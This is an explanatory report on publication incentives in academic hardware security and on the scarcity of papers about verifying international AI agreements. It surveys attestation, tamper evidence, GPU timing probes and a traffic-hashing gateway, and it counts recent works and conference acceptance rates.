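# Publication incentives in hardware-security research and the scarcity of papers on AI treaty verification

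## What is a treaty verification paper, and why would hardware-security researchers write one?

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Researchers have begun to work out how states might verify agreements on artificial intelligence, and many of their proposals depend on secure chips, sensors or network devices that report how a data centre uses its computing power. Most of these proposals have come from policy institutes and AI-safety groups, and few from the academics who design and break secure chips, although the problem seems to fall within their field.

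### The verification task

Suppose two states agree that neither will deploy a large new AI model until it has passed certain safety tests. Each suspects the other will cheat. Each also treats its models, training data and code as secrets, so neither will let foreign inspectors copy them. Verification has to give each side good evidence that the other is complying without revealing those secrets.

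*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement mechanisms, divides such an agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical mechanisms that check compliance. Hardware engineers can contribute most to the mechanisms. The rules can set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible, and require the parties to account for all computing above it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the policy institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) focus on work that takes thousands of high-end AI chips several months. They borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the government or company whose compliance is at issue, and the verifier is the government body or third party that checks it.

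In their analysis, a prover can cheat in four ways. It can lie about what a declared computation was, honestly declare a computation that breaks the rules and hope that nobody notices, run undeclared work in a declared data centre, or run undeclared work in a hidden one. A sensible cheat picks the method the verifier is least likely to catch, so a scheme is roughly as strong as its ability to detect that method.

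Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, address undeclared work in a declared data centre. They propose putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world to compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to send the matching data to a secure facility that checks them without showing them to the verifier. A random sample is enough because, if a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, 3,200 checks will detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, however much traffic there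 is.

The design is awkward because neither side trusts the other. The prover might smuggle results out in innocent-looking traffic, and the verifier might use the device to steal data. Cankaya and colleagues therefore avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust. A passive optical splitter lets the prover see everything that travels to the verifier, and the two sides jointly generate any random numbers the device needs.

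A paper is clearly a treaty verification paper if its main contribution is a technical means for one state, or its agent, to check another's compliance with an agreement. A paper on breaking the security features of a commercial AI chip would not count, even if treaty negotiators could learn a lot from it.

### Four ideas from hardware security

Remote attestation is a signed report that a device sends to a distant verifier about the hardware and software it is running. In the usual scheme, the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it. On request, the chip signs those hashes together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can replay an old report. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. Under a treaty, this could show that a chip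 in another country is running software that logs its work faithfully. Each chip then needs an identity that nobody can copy, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that basic serial numbers are not secure against an adversary. Experience with PCs suggests a further limit, since Verbauwhede (2021), in *Hardware Security*, a reference chapter in the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, reports that the software on a whole machine grows too complex for anyone to measure every valid configuration.

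A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues want to use the version that chip companies sell as Confidential Computing. Both parties first inspect a test program. Each then supplies encrypted data that only this program, running on this hardware, can decrypt. The hardware runs the program and signs the result. The verifier could therefore test a model without seeing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The prover could not see the test questions and prepare the model for them. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. Baker and colleagues still expect current implementations to be hackable.

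All of this equipment would sit in the prover's own buildings, so tamper evidence matters. Verbauwhede distinguishes tamper evidence from tamper resistance. Tamper evidence leaves proof that somebody interfered, such as a broken seal or a reading from a light sensor inside an opened chip package. Tamper resistance adds obstacles, such as coatings or dense metal layers that make the circuits holding the keys hard to probe. The US standard FIPS 140-2 requires tamper evidence from its second security level and tamper resistance from its third. A treaty might need only tamper evidence, but Baker and colleagues note that merely tamper-evident chips would require random inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a harsher option, an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone breaks in, and estimates that it is one to five years away.

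Side channels leak information through a device's physical behaviour, such as how long a calculation takes, how much power it draws, or what electromagnetic radiation it gives off. Verbauwhede points out that ordinary tamper evidence doesn't reveal these attacks, because the attacker only observes and the device runs normally. A prover who recovered a chip's attestation key from power measurements could forge its reports. An inspector with a probe close to the chips might pick up the secrets that the treaty was meant to protect. Cankaya and colleagues worry about a related trick, in which the prover hides a message in the timing of network packets, and their device re-times the packets to erase it. Side channels can also help the verifier. Baker and colleagues list power meters among their verification tools, because a data centre's power draw gives an estimate of how much computing it did.

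### The field and its venues

Academic hardware security studies the components that everyone else in computing takes on trust. Its subjects range from whole secure platforms to malicious circuits hidden in a chip. The field came partly from cryptography and partly from chip engineering.

Until the early 1990s cryptographers published mostly at three general conferences. In December 1998 two electrical engineering professors, Çetin Kaya Koç and Christof Paar, invited papers for the first workshop on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems (CHES). Paar (1998), in *Crypto Workshop CFP*, hoped it would fill the gap between cryptography research and its applications, and the list of topics already included tamper resistance. A decade later Paar (2009), in *Crypto Engineering*, recalled that he had first thought of the subject as making public-key cryptography run fast. Side-channel and fault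 attacks then appeared between 1996 and 1998 and shocked the smart-card industry. He said researchers had "discovered a great new area to generate research papers" and chose CHES as the place to publish them. This was one of several guesses he gave about why the workshop grew, along with dot-com money and good food.

The other line began with people who test chips for manufacturing faults. Forte, Bhunia and colleagues (2019), in *IEEE International Symposium on Hardware Oriented Security and Trust (HOST)*, trace it to a 2005 American defence report, which raised concerns that chips from overseas factories might not match their designs. Two researchers from the chip-testing community started HOST in 2008 as a one-day workshop alongside the Design Automation Conference, a meeting for chip designers, and it became an independent event in 2014. HOST was founded to address the problem of chips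 from suppliers the buyer cannot trust, and a treaty verifier would face a similar problem.

CHES and HOST remain the specialist venues, but hardware papers also go to the large general security conferences, above all USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P). Security Delta's *Apply now for ACM CCS 2026* counts these two among a "Big Four", with ACM CCS and NDSS. The general conferences reach more readers. According to Forte and colleagues, HOST had an h5-index of 25 in July 2019, meaning that 25 of its papers from the previous five years had at least 25 citations each, while IEEE S&P had an h5-index of 72. Part of that gap is due to size, since IEEE S&P was receiving about four times as many submissions. The general conferences also have different emphases. NDSS describes its focus as system design and implementation, while ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* says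 that any committee member may have to review a paper, whatever its subject.

### How a submission becomes a publication

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at refereed conferences, while most other sciences use journals. The usual explanation is that conferences publish faster. People in the field commonly say that hiring and promotion committees give the most weight to papers at a few selective conferences. CHES is a conference of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), but since 2018 its accepted papers have appeared in a journal, *IACR Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems* (TCHES), which Ruhr University Bochum publishes. IACR's *FAQ* says that authors may list these papers under journal publications on a CV that separates the two kinds. This advice suggests that some people who read CVs care about the difference, but it is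 weak evidence of how much they care.

USENIX's calendar for the first round of its 2027 symposium is typical. Authors had to register a title and a fixed list of names by 18 August 2026. A week later, they had to submit an anonymous paper with at most 13 pages of main text. The programme committee, the researchers who review submissions and decide which to accept, sent early rejections on 6 October. The remaining authors had a week in November to submit a rebuttal, a written reply to the reviews, and decisions were due on 3 December. Some acceptances are conditional on a "shepherd", usually one of the reviewers, approving final changes. Authors present the accepted papers the following August.

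How long a rejection delays a paper depends on the venue. USENIX does not let authors resubmit a paper from the first round to the second. IEEE's rules for S&P 2027 allow only acceptance or rejection, and authors cannot resubmit a rejected paper until a year after its original submission date. TCHES has more lenient rules. IACR's *CHES 2026* call provides for at least three reviewers and four deadlines a year, and it lets authors resubmit a paper after a "major revision", ideally to the same reviewers. Authors can try another conference, but misjudging the audience for an unusual paper may delay it by most of a year.

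### Threat models, attack papers and design papers

Security researchers usually call a system secure only under a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what it can do, what it wants, and which parts of the system the designer trusts. Paar's talk includes an example of how changing the threat model can change whether the same cipher is secure. The cipher is KeeLoq, which is found in many car keys and garage-door openers. If the attacker can study only the cipher's inputs and outputs, the best mathematical attack he cited needed about 65,000 encryptions and worked only against some ways of deriving the keys. If the attacker can also hold the remote control and measure its power consumption, it can extract the secret key in a few minutes with 5 to 30 measurements and less than $1,000 of equipment.

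A design paper mainly contributes a defence, a protocol or a working secure system, while an attack paper mainly shows that a system can fail. HOST has published a well-known example of each. Both concern physically unclonable functions, circuits that use tiny random differences between chips as a kind of fingerprint. At the 2008 workshop, Kumar and colleagues presented the first such circuit that engineers could build on any FPGA, a common type of reprogrammable chip. In 2013, Helfmeier and colleagues presented the first clone of a physically unclonable function. Many papers describe both an attack and a fix, so the label depends on which is the main contribution. Cankaya and colleagues' paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, is both a design paper and a treaty verification paper.

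Hardware-security researchers have reasons to write such papers themselves. Some of the unsolved problems Baker and colleagues list would fit in a call for papers from CHES or HOST: checking that a scanned chip matches its design files, building open and heavily vetted hardware for attestation, making tamper-resistant server enclosures, and then having skilled attackers try to defeat the results. IEEE's topics for HOST 2027 already include attestation, trusted execution environments and hardware Trojans. A treaty would give this existing expertise an important application.

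One explanation for the shortage is that programme committees at the top venues may prefer new attacks to new system designs. If they do, a researcher with a year to spend will do better by breaking an existing chip than by designing a verification device that no state has yet asked for.

Another obstacle is that nobody has published an academic threat model for treaty verification. Without agreement on what the prover can do and what the verifier may see, researchers have no fixed requirements to design for, and reviewers have no standard for judging the result.

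Colleagues and hiring committees may not see work close to policy as research, so a young academic who needs to publish at a handful of conferences may decide not to do it.

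## How rare are such papers, and who has written them?

A strict count of the works below gives one treaty verification paper at a refereed conference in 2025 and 2026. That paper, a design by Cankaya and colleagues for fingerprinting a data centre's traffic, appeared at a machine-learning conference. A looser count gives ten works, none of which names a hardware-security conference or journal as its venue.

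### The counting rule

The census covers works dated 2025 or 2026 that propose, build or assess technical ways to check how somebody uses AI hardware, with AI governance as a stated purpose. They fall into three groups. A treaty design is a treaty verification paper in the full sense. A treaty survey collects, combines or rates verification methods. A governance paper covers a technical method that treaty negotiators could borrow, but is aimed at least as much at export controls, domestic regulation or oversight in general.

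Ten is a minimum, because these works did not come from a systematic search. Cankaya and colleagues alone cite two more that might qualify: a 2025 workshop paper by James Petrie on a component that would monitor an AI chip's memory traffic, and an April 2026 Oxford report by Aytunç Ilhan and colleagues on verifiable chip manufacturing. Petrie and one of Ilhan's co-authors also wrote works among the ten, so a longer list would probably add more works than new authors.

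### Reports from 2025

Three institutes published long reports on verifying AI agreements. In July 2025, RAND published the working paper by Baker and colleagues, and Oxford published *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation, published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, which had been circulating since 2024.

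All three are surveys or combined plans that cover much more than chips. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, who wrote *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found up to a hundred separate policies in one of them, MIRI's. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors. Only four include on-chip verification: the three institute reports and a draft agreement that Scher also co-wrote. Proposals that rely on hardware security therefore come from an even smaller group of people than other AI-treaty proposals.

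Petrie and Onni Aarne's three-part series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposes adding a "guarantee processor", which would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor every instruction and all data going in and out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this processor with two other ways of counting a chip's operations. Engineers could protect a single processor more easily than a whole chip, but it would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. An earlier design by Petrie spreads the job over 10,000 small security blocks. With under 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would together take up less than 1% of an NVIDIA H100, which has 80 billion, but a cheat could physically access each one. The cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters that H100s already contain.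 Ansari considers these the weakest against a determined cheat, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. The flexHEG series counts here as a governance paper, since a domestic regulator could use the same processor.

The 2025 work closest to academic hardware security grew out of a workshop. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, set out what they had learned in August 2024 from a meeting of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They discuss four mechanisms:

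- The hardware could produce trustworthy reports about a training run, such as how much computing it took.
- Encrypted links between chips could show which chips are working together, and could cap the number.
- Chips could report their location, which would help to enforce export controls.
- With "offline licensing", a chip would only perform certain operations while its owner holds a valid licence.

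Six of the ten authors are academics who work on hardware security or close to it: Vincent Immler, Aydin Aysu, Kanad Basu, Shivam Bhasin, Stjepan Picek and Ankur Srivastava. Their report is good evidence that the field has not overlooked the problem, but it is an agenda, with no new device or experiment. The authors also have uses in mind besides international agreements. They suggest that a company such as NVIDIA might use the mechanisms to stop customers from training AI on chips it sold for gaming. The open problems they list include two that are recognisably hardware security: tamper protection that could withstand a state, and designs that work across different chips and network layouts.

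### Papers from 2026

Ansari, who works in the engineering school of the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. The ones most needed for treaties are among the least mature, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari also claims that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote almost all of the governance literature without engaging with the engineering in detail, and that the hardware-security literature "rarely engages with governance applications". Both claims appear in the introduction as impressions, without a count of papers to support them. The first seems too strong, given flexHEG and the workshop report, but the second fits the conference lists discussed below.

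Chip designers could solve only part of the problem, because secure hardware helps only with chips that a verifier already knows about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden facilities becomes intractable before monitoring declared ones does. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

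*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), by Tee of the fellowship programme Pivotal Research and Happel of the company TamperSec, takes on the narrower task of checking that a chip is where it should be. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The owner could cheat by moving the chip and leaving behind a decoy that holds a copy of its secret key, so Tee and Happel identify the chip by its physical quirks. Their program makes parts of the GPU race to increment a shared counter, and the order they reach it in differs from chip to chip. A seed from the server changes the race each time, so the owner can't replay an old answer. In 480 runs on 24 NVIDIA H200s, Tee and Happel matched a fingerprint to the right chip 98.8% of the time, and every time when they took the better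 of two runs.

Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and light travels very far in that time. If the owner found a way to finish 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved could hide a move of up to about 4,300 kilometres. Tee and Happel acknowledge that speed-ups would undermine the scheme, and that it needs testing on many more chips and over the chips' working lives.

Their technique came from academic security research. They improved a method that Hohentanner and colleagues presented at a wireless security conference in 2025 as a privacy risk to web users. They also cite an NDSS 2022 paper on GPU fingerprinting co-written by Yuval Yarom, whom IACR lists as co-chair of the CHES 2026 programme committee. NDSS, one of the top security conferences, published GPU fingerprinting as a way to identify people's devices, while its use for verification appeared at a workshop.

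The remaining two papers contain the most detailed engineering in the census. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests whether an outsider can tell that a GPU is busy. Monfared, Ganji and their colleagues wrote it at two American universities, and all of their other work cited in the paper is in hardware security. The second paper, by Cankaya and colleagues, has one author from RWTH Aachen University. Cankaya is affiliated with MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, and with a new hardware lab at Oxford.

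| Work | Institutions | Where it appeared | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) | MIRI | Institute report | Treaty survey |
| O'Gara and colleagues' workshop report (May 2025) | RAND, University of Zagreb, Radboud University and others | Preprint | Governance paper |
| Baker and colleagues (July 2025) | RAND | Institute working paper | Treaty survey |
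| Harack and colleagues (July 2025) | University of Oxford | Institute report | Treaty survey |
| Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG series (2025) | flexHEG initiative | The initiative's website | Governance paper |
| Monfared and colleagues (February 2026) | Worcester Polytechnic Institute, University of Massachusetts Amherst | Preprint | Governance paper |
| Ansari (April 2026) | University of Chester | Preprint | Treaty survey |
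| *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) | Existential Risk Observatory | Institute paper | Treaty survey |
| Tee and Happel (2026) | Pivotal Research, TamperSec | ICML workshop | Governance paper |
| Cankaya and colleagues (2026) | MATS, University of Oxford, SaferAI, Martian, RWTH Aachen University | ICML main proceedings | Treaty design |

### Probing a GPU that nobody trusts

Monfared, Ganji and Shahin Tajik work at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, and Daniel Holcomb works at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They assume the worst case, in which the operator may have modified both the GPU and its host computer, so the verifier cannot trust the chip's counters or its signed reports. They give the GPU tasks of known difficulty and time the answers, which come late if the GPU is busy with something else. They built four such probes, each stressing a different part of the chip.

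The proof-of-work probe uses a puzzle from cryptocurrencies. The challenger sends a fresh random number, and the GPU must find an input *x* whose hash H(*x*) falls below a target, which in practice it can only do by guessing. If each guess succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* guesses on average, while the challenger can check the answer with a single hash. Monfared and colleagues chose a hash function that also uses a lot of memory. On an NVIDIA T4, running a small language model alongside the puzzle slowed the solving somewhat, and running a larger one slowed it more. A drawback is that the solving time varies widely by chance. It follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so even an average over 100 puzzles is typically off by about 10%.

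A delay function gives much steadier times. The GPU squares a large number repeatedly, and each squaring depends on the previous result, so extra processors cannot shorten the chain. When Monfared and colleagues ran 256 chains in parallel on the T4, the solving time grew almost in proportion to chain length, with little scatter. These calculations use the GPU's general-purpose cores, and the probe mainly reveals other work on those cores.

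AI models do most of their arithmetic in other circuits, specialised for multiplying matrices, so the third probe makes the GPU multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. To check whether *C* = *AB*, the challenger picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which at this size takes roughly 10,000 times less work than repeating the multiplication. A wrong product passes one such check with a probability of at most 1/2, so it passes all five that Monfared and colleagues use with a probability of at most 1/32. On an H100, larger language models again caused longer delays.

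For these three probes, the acceptance rule is a comparison of averages. The challenger chooses λ_min, the lowest acceptable number of solved rounds per second. It times each round, subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay, and computes the mean time T̄ over the rounds with correct answers. It accepts if

T̄ ≤ 1/λ_min

and otherwise rejects. If the GPU has to solve two rounds per second, for example, the average must not exceed half a second. In the published algorithm, wrong answers simply drop out of the average. An operator could exploit this by sending nonsense whenever a puzzle was taking too long, so a working protocol would have to penalise bad answers as well. Passing the test would show that the GPU had enough capacity left for the puzzles. It wouldn't show what else the GPU had computed.

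The fourth probe, which runs only occasionally, tests memory. The challenger fills 60 GB of an H100's fast on-board memory with incompressible random data. At unpredictable moments, at most two minutes apart, it sends a random number, and the GPU has to compute a hash that depends on both that number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data into the host computer's memory to make room for an AI model, the GPU has to fetch them over a slower connection. This adds a delay of about *S*/*B*, where *S* is the amount of data and *B* is the connection's bandwidth. Across 550 tests, the gap between response times with the data on the GPU and with the data in the host's memory exceeded 350 milliseconds. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same GPU, some of the data spilled into the host's memory and the answers were visibly late.

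The memory probe looks the most useful of the four. The continuous probes raised power use and slowed legitimate work, whereas this one had almost no effect on either. But it takes up 60 GB on a chip that usually has 80, and a compliant operator couldn't use that memory. It would suit an agreement to keep chips idle, or to run only small models on them, better than one that allows declared training at full scale.

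The experiments also leave out an intelligent opponent. For the main memory test, Monfared and colleagues placed the data in one memory or the other themselves and showed that the timings differ, but they did not have anyone try to fake a fast answer. They report no rates of false alarms or missed violations, and leave the choice of thresholds to future work. They also accept that an operator could pass the puzzles to another GPU of the same model, which would be a serious gap if a state had undeclared H100s. They describe the measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, rather than full adversarial resistance or proofs", and say that they did not set out to design a protocol. The paper therefore counts as a governance paper here, even though its authors come from hardware security. The preprint lists no conference or journal.

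### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Cankaya and colleagues call the device that hashes a data centre's traffic a Secure Gateway Device. It would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. Each packet has a payload, such as part of a chatbot's answer, and a header with delivery information. The device hashes the payload and cleans the header.

The headers need cleaning because they contain arbitrary numbers in which somebody could hide a message. For instance, a client that connects to the data centre can choose its own port number, so it could use 5000 to mean zero and 5001 to mean one. At 1,000 connections a second, this would carry about 10 MB a day. The device replaces such numbers with random ones and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. Replacing them according to a fixed rule would also close the channel, but outsiders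 could then predict the numbers and hijack connections.

Whoever controlled the random numbers could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them with a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a number and commits to it, so it can't change the number, but doesn't reveal it yet. After both sides reveal their numbers, the device combines them bit by bit. The result is random as long as one side chose at random. The two sides prepare the numbers in bulk and use them in strict order, so the protocol doesn't delay the traffic.

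Both sides still need to know that the device follows these rules. They can check this with the optical splitters, which are only pieces of fibre that send part of the light down a second path and have no processor to corrupt. A splitter on the line to the verifier lets the prover recompute the hashes from its copy and confirm that nothing else is leaving, while an optical isolator stops the prover from interfering with the original signal. Other splitters let each side check the components that the other side controls.

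Hashes can leak secrets if there are few possible inputs. Chatbots often send one token (a word or part of a word) per packet, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. A verifier that knew the rest of the packet could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the one that matches. With a month of computing on one specialised chip, it could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together. They calculate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have to store at most about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

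A larger problem is that the prover could hide messages in the AI model's answers. The verifier's side checks an answer by running the same model on the same question. Because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different runs, the check has to tolerate small discrepancies, which could hide about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, where every GPU is busy and the prover controls every answer, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Fake hardware failures would carry only about a thousand bits a day. Cankaya and colleagues expect that software which gives identical results every time could remove most of this hidden capacity, and they point to recent models that already run this way. Until then, the gateway would be much better at stopping careless cheating than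 cheating planned by a state.

They leave it to others to find hidden data centres, decide which workloads an agreement should allow, and replay the computations to check that the prover described them truthfully. The device doesn't restrict incoming messages. It also can't stop a secret computation inside the building, only make it hard to get the results out, and it works only if inspectors make sure that there is no other way out, such as a radio signal or the power line. Nobody has built one yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, although others have built devices that clean traffic at that speed. One of these was NetWarden, presented at USENIX Security in 2020. As with GPU fingerprinting, an important part of the design first appeared at a leading security conference, for a purpose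 unrelated to treaties.

### What the conference lists show

None of the 78 papers on two lists from specialist venues appears from its title to be about treaty verification or any other kind of AI governance. HOST's *Accepted Papers (Preliminary List)* has 18 papers for 2026, and IACR's *TCHES 2026 Artifacts* has 60 papers from the CHES journal whose authors also shared code, data or other supporting material. These lists are a partial test of how rare the subject is at such venues.

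If 4% of the papers at these venues were about treaty verification, a random sample of 78 would miss all of them only about one time in 25, so the subject is unlikely to be common there. But the sample could easily miss a handful of papers a year. It also isn't random, because HOST had not finished its list and a conceptual design is probably less likely than an attack or an implementation to come with code to share. The check did not cover HOST or CHES in 2025, or USENIX Security or IEEE S&P in either year.

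AI itself is a popular subject, and about a third of the titles on HOST's list concern attacks on AI models through hardware, or defences against them. One paper is about flipping bits in a language model's memory, and another is about a processor that hides an AI system's side channels. Most of this work seems to protect the model's owner from somebody else, whereas treaty verification has to check whether the owner is complying.

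The CHES list includes work that would be useful to a treaty verifier. One paper is on monitoring a security mesh, a web of fine conductors that reveals when somebody cuts into a device. Two others are on reconstructing a chip's circuits from the physical chip, which is close to checking that a scanned chip matches its design files, a problem RAND lists as unsolved. A negotiator's technical adviser could learn a lot from these papers, but none of them combines these techniques.

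If a conference accepted no such papers, reviewers may have rejected the ones submitted, or nobody may have submitted any. Conferences do not normally publish the titles of rejected papers, so accepted-paper lists cannot show which happened.

### The same people on both sides

Some of the researchers who decide what CHES publishes have worked on AI governance. IACR's programme committee for CHES 2026 has nearly a hundred members, including Ganji and Tajik, who wrote the GPU-probing paper, and Picek, who co-wrote the workshop report with O'Gara and colleagues. Picek also sits on the 2026 committee of IEEE's European Symposium on Security and Privacy. Three people are too few to make the CHES committee sympathetic to a new subject.

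Aysu, another author of the workshop report, still publishes at CHES on more familiar subjects. His 2026 paper there, with Jinyi Qiu, describes a side channel in FALCON, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. He is also a faculty affiliate of the Hardware AI Governance Lab, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative set up to turn governance ideas into hardware designs and early prototypes. Amro Awad and Robert Trager direct the lab, and Ihsen Alouani is the other faculty affiliate. The lab planned to release its first design profile in late 2026. Its stated interests include agreements between states with little trust in each other, so it may well produce more treaty designs.

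The lab's membership also shows how few people are behind the existing literature. Its members Harack, Thiergart, Petrie, Aysu and Cankaya contributed to five of the ten works in the census: the Oxford and MIRI reports, the flexHEG series, the workshop report and the gateway design. Gabriel Kulp links the work of two more institutions, as an author of both the RAND paper and the workshop report. The ten works, produced in two years, come from far fewer than ten independent groups, so they are weaker evidence of a small field taking shape than their number might suggest.

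## What do the calls for papers and the reviewers ask for?

CHES, HOST, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now invite papers on most of the components a verification system would need, but none of them lists treaties, arms control or AI governance as a topic. A researcher could still submit a treaty verification paper to any of the four, where it would face the same reviewers as every other submission. Reviewers at IEEE S&P reject about seven papers in eight.

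### Topics that would admit one

A paper on a tamper-evident enclosure for servers would fit best at CHES. IACR's list of topics for 2026 includes tampering and tamper-resistance, along with hardware Trojans and reverse engineering, which would cover checking a scanned chip against its design files. It also includes trusted execution environments and "isolation and monitoring hardware for cyberresilience". That last topic nearly describes the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, although "cyberresilience" suggests a device that protects its owner instead of monitoring it. Another topic is the engineering of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A prover might one day use them to show that a training run followed the rules. But CHES is a conference on cryptographic implementations, so a paper about power meters or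 satellite images would seem out of place.

HOST has moved towards the subject. IEEE's call for HOST 2026 listed machine learning, cloud computing and sensor networks as examples of system security. The 2027 call adds attestation, secure boot and provenance (where a device came from and who has handled it). It also replaces "odometers" with "hardware meters". In this field, an odometer is a circuit that measures how worn a chip is, mostly to catch used chips sold as new, and hardware metering usually means helping a designer keep track of the chips made from its design. A paper on counting a chip's computations would clearly be related to topics on the list, though neither odometers nor hardware metering is the same thing. Aydin Aysu, one of the two vice programme chairs for HOST 2026, co-wrote the workshop report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, so at least one person near the top of that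 committee knew the subject well.

The general conferences list more topics that could fit such a paper. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which covers the 2027 symposium, invites work on secure computer architectures, side channels and the detection of malicious or counterfeit hardware. A gateway paper could also fit under network infrastructure or new cryptographic protocols with real-world uses. USENIX also lists a policy topic but groups it with usability and education under "Human Aspects", where the reviewers probably have more experience with studies of people than with hardware.

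IEEE listed hardware security, security architectures and protocol security among the topics for S&P 2026. Two other entries are less relevant to treaty verification than they sound. "Formal methods and verification" is about proving that a system meets its specification, and "security and privacy policies" can mean the rules a piece of software enforces as well as government policies.

### Rules that could keep one out

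Both general conferences can reject a paper without full review if it has no clear application to security or privacy. At USENIX, the application must be to the security or privacy of computing systems, and the chairs can reject a paper without review for any reason they think necessary, including poor fit.

A strict chair could use this clause against a treaty verification paper, because the paper's purpose is to find out whether a government is keeping a promise, and the computers involved may be working exactly as their owner wishes. But the paper also has an attacker, secrets to protect and a device that must withstand interference, as security papers normally do. I expect the clause to exclude papers on inspection schedules or compute thresholds but not papers on attestation or hidden communication channels, particularly if they open with the technical problem and present the treaty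 as its application.

USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025) set extra conditions for machine-learning papers at the 2026 USENIX Security symposium. It warned that the chairs would reject these papers without review unless they mattered to the wider systems-security community. Each paper also had to set out a threat model covering the attackers, the parts of the system exposed to them, and how general and practical the attack is. A paper on replaying AI computations to check a prover's declarations might fall under this rule. It would then have to explain what the prover gains by lying and how the prover might try, which a paper on this subject should do anyway.

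Page limits are more of a nuisance than a barrier. A treaty verification paper tends to run long because it has to explain an unfamiliar setting, describe a device, defend it against two parties who distrust each other and report experiments. HOST 2026 allowed only 10 pages, not counting references. IACR allows 20 for CHES, but these are single-column pages and include appendices. In exceptional cases IACR accepts up to 40 pages, but authors have to ask at least a week before the deadline, with a draft and a justification, and the editors may put off the decision until the next volume. USENIX and IEEE both allow 13 two-column pages of main text. USENIX sets no limit on appendices at submission, while IEEE allows five more pages for appendices and references together. Reviewers for both can ignore the appendices, so any important security argument has to go in the main text.

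Policy institutes would also have to change how they publicize their work. Both conferences review papers anonymously. Authors may post preprints and give talks during review, but IEEE asks them not to advertise their results widely, and USENIX warns against publicity that seems meant to reveal their identity to reviewers. An institute that wants to brief officials and journalists on the day it finishes a report might not want to wait several months for a decision.

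### How many papers get in

IEEE S&P accepted 253 of the 1,995 papers submitted for 2026, or 12.7%, with almost the same rate in both rounds, according to *Reviewing at S&P 2026* by mohannadcse, a member of its programme committee. NDSS 2025 accepted 211 of 1,311 valid submissions, or 16.1% (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025, *NDSS’25 Statistics*). CHES and HOST are specialist venues, and their rates may be quite different.

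USENIX Security received 2,385 submissions for 2025. In a workshop talk, *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, Doupé (2025) quotes the chairs as saying that they rejected 350 of these for breaking the submission rules. That is about one in seven submissions rejected before anyone had judged the research. First-time authors probably face a higher risk of such a rejection than a group that submits every year.

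The conferences have grown quickly. According to EURECOM's *System Security Circus* (2022), the four leading conferences together received 3,908 papers in 2022, while the 2025 and 2026 figures above for just three of them add up to about 5,700. Submissions to NDSS rose from 694 in 2024 to 1,311 in 2025, and its 167 committee members wrote 3,629 reviews, nearly 22 each. Christina Pöpper, who co-chaired the committee, wrote for NDSS that this growth could lead to rushed reviews and make it harder to tell new contributions from incremental ones. Reviewers now have less time for papers on unfamiliar problems, which take longer than most to review.

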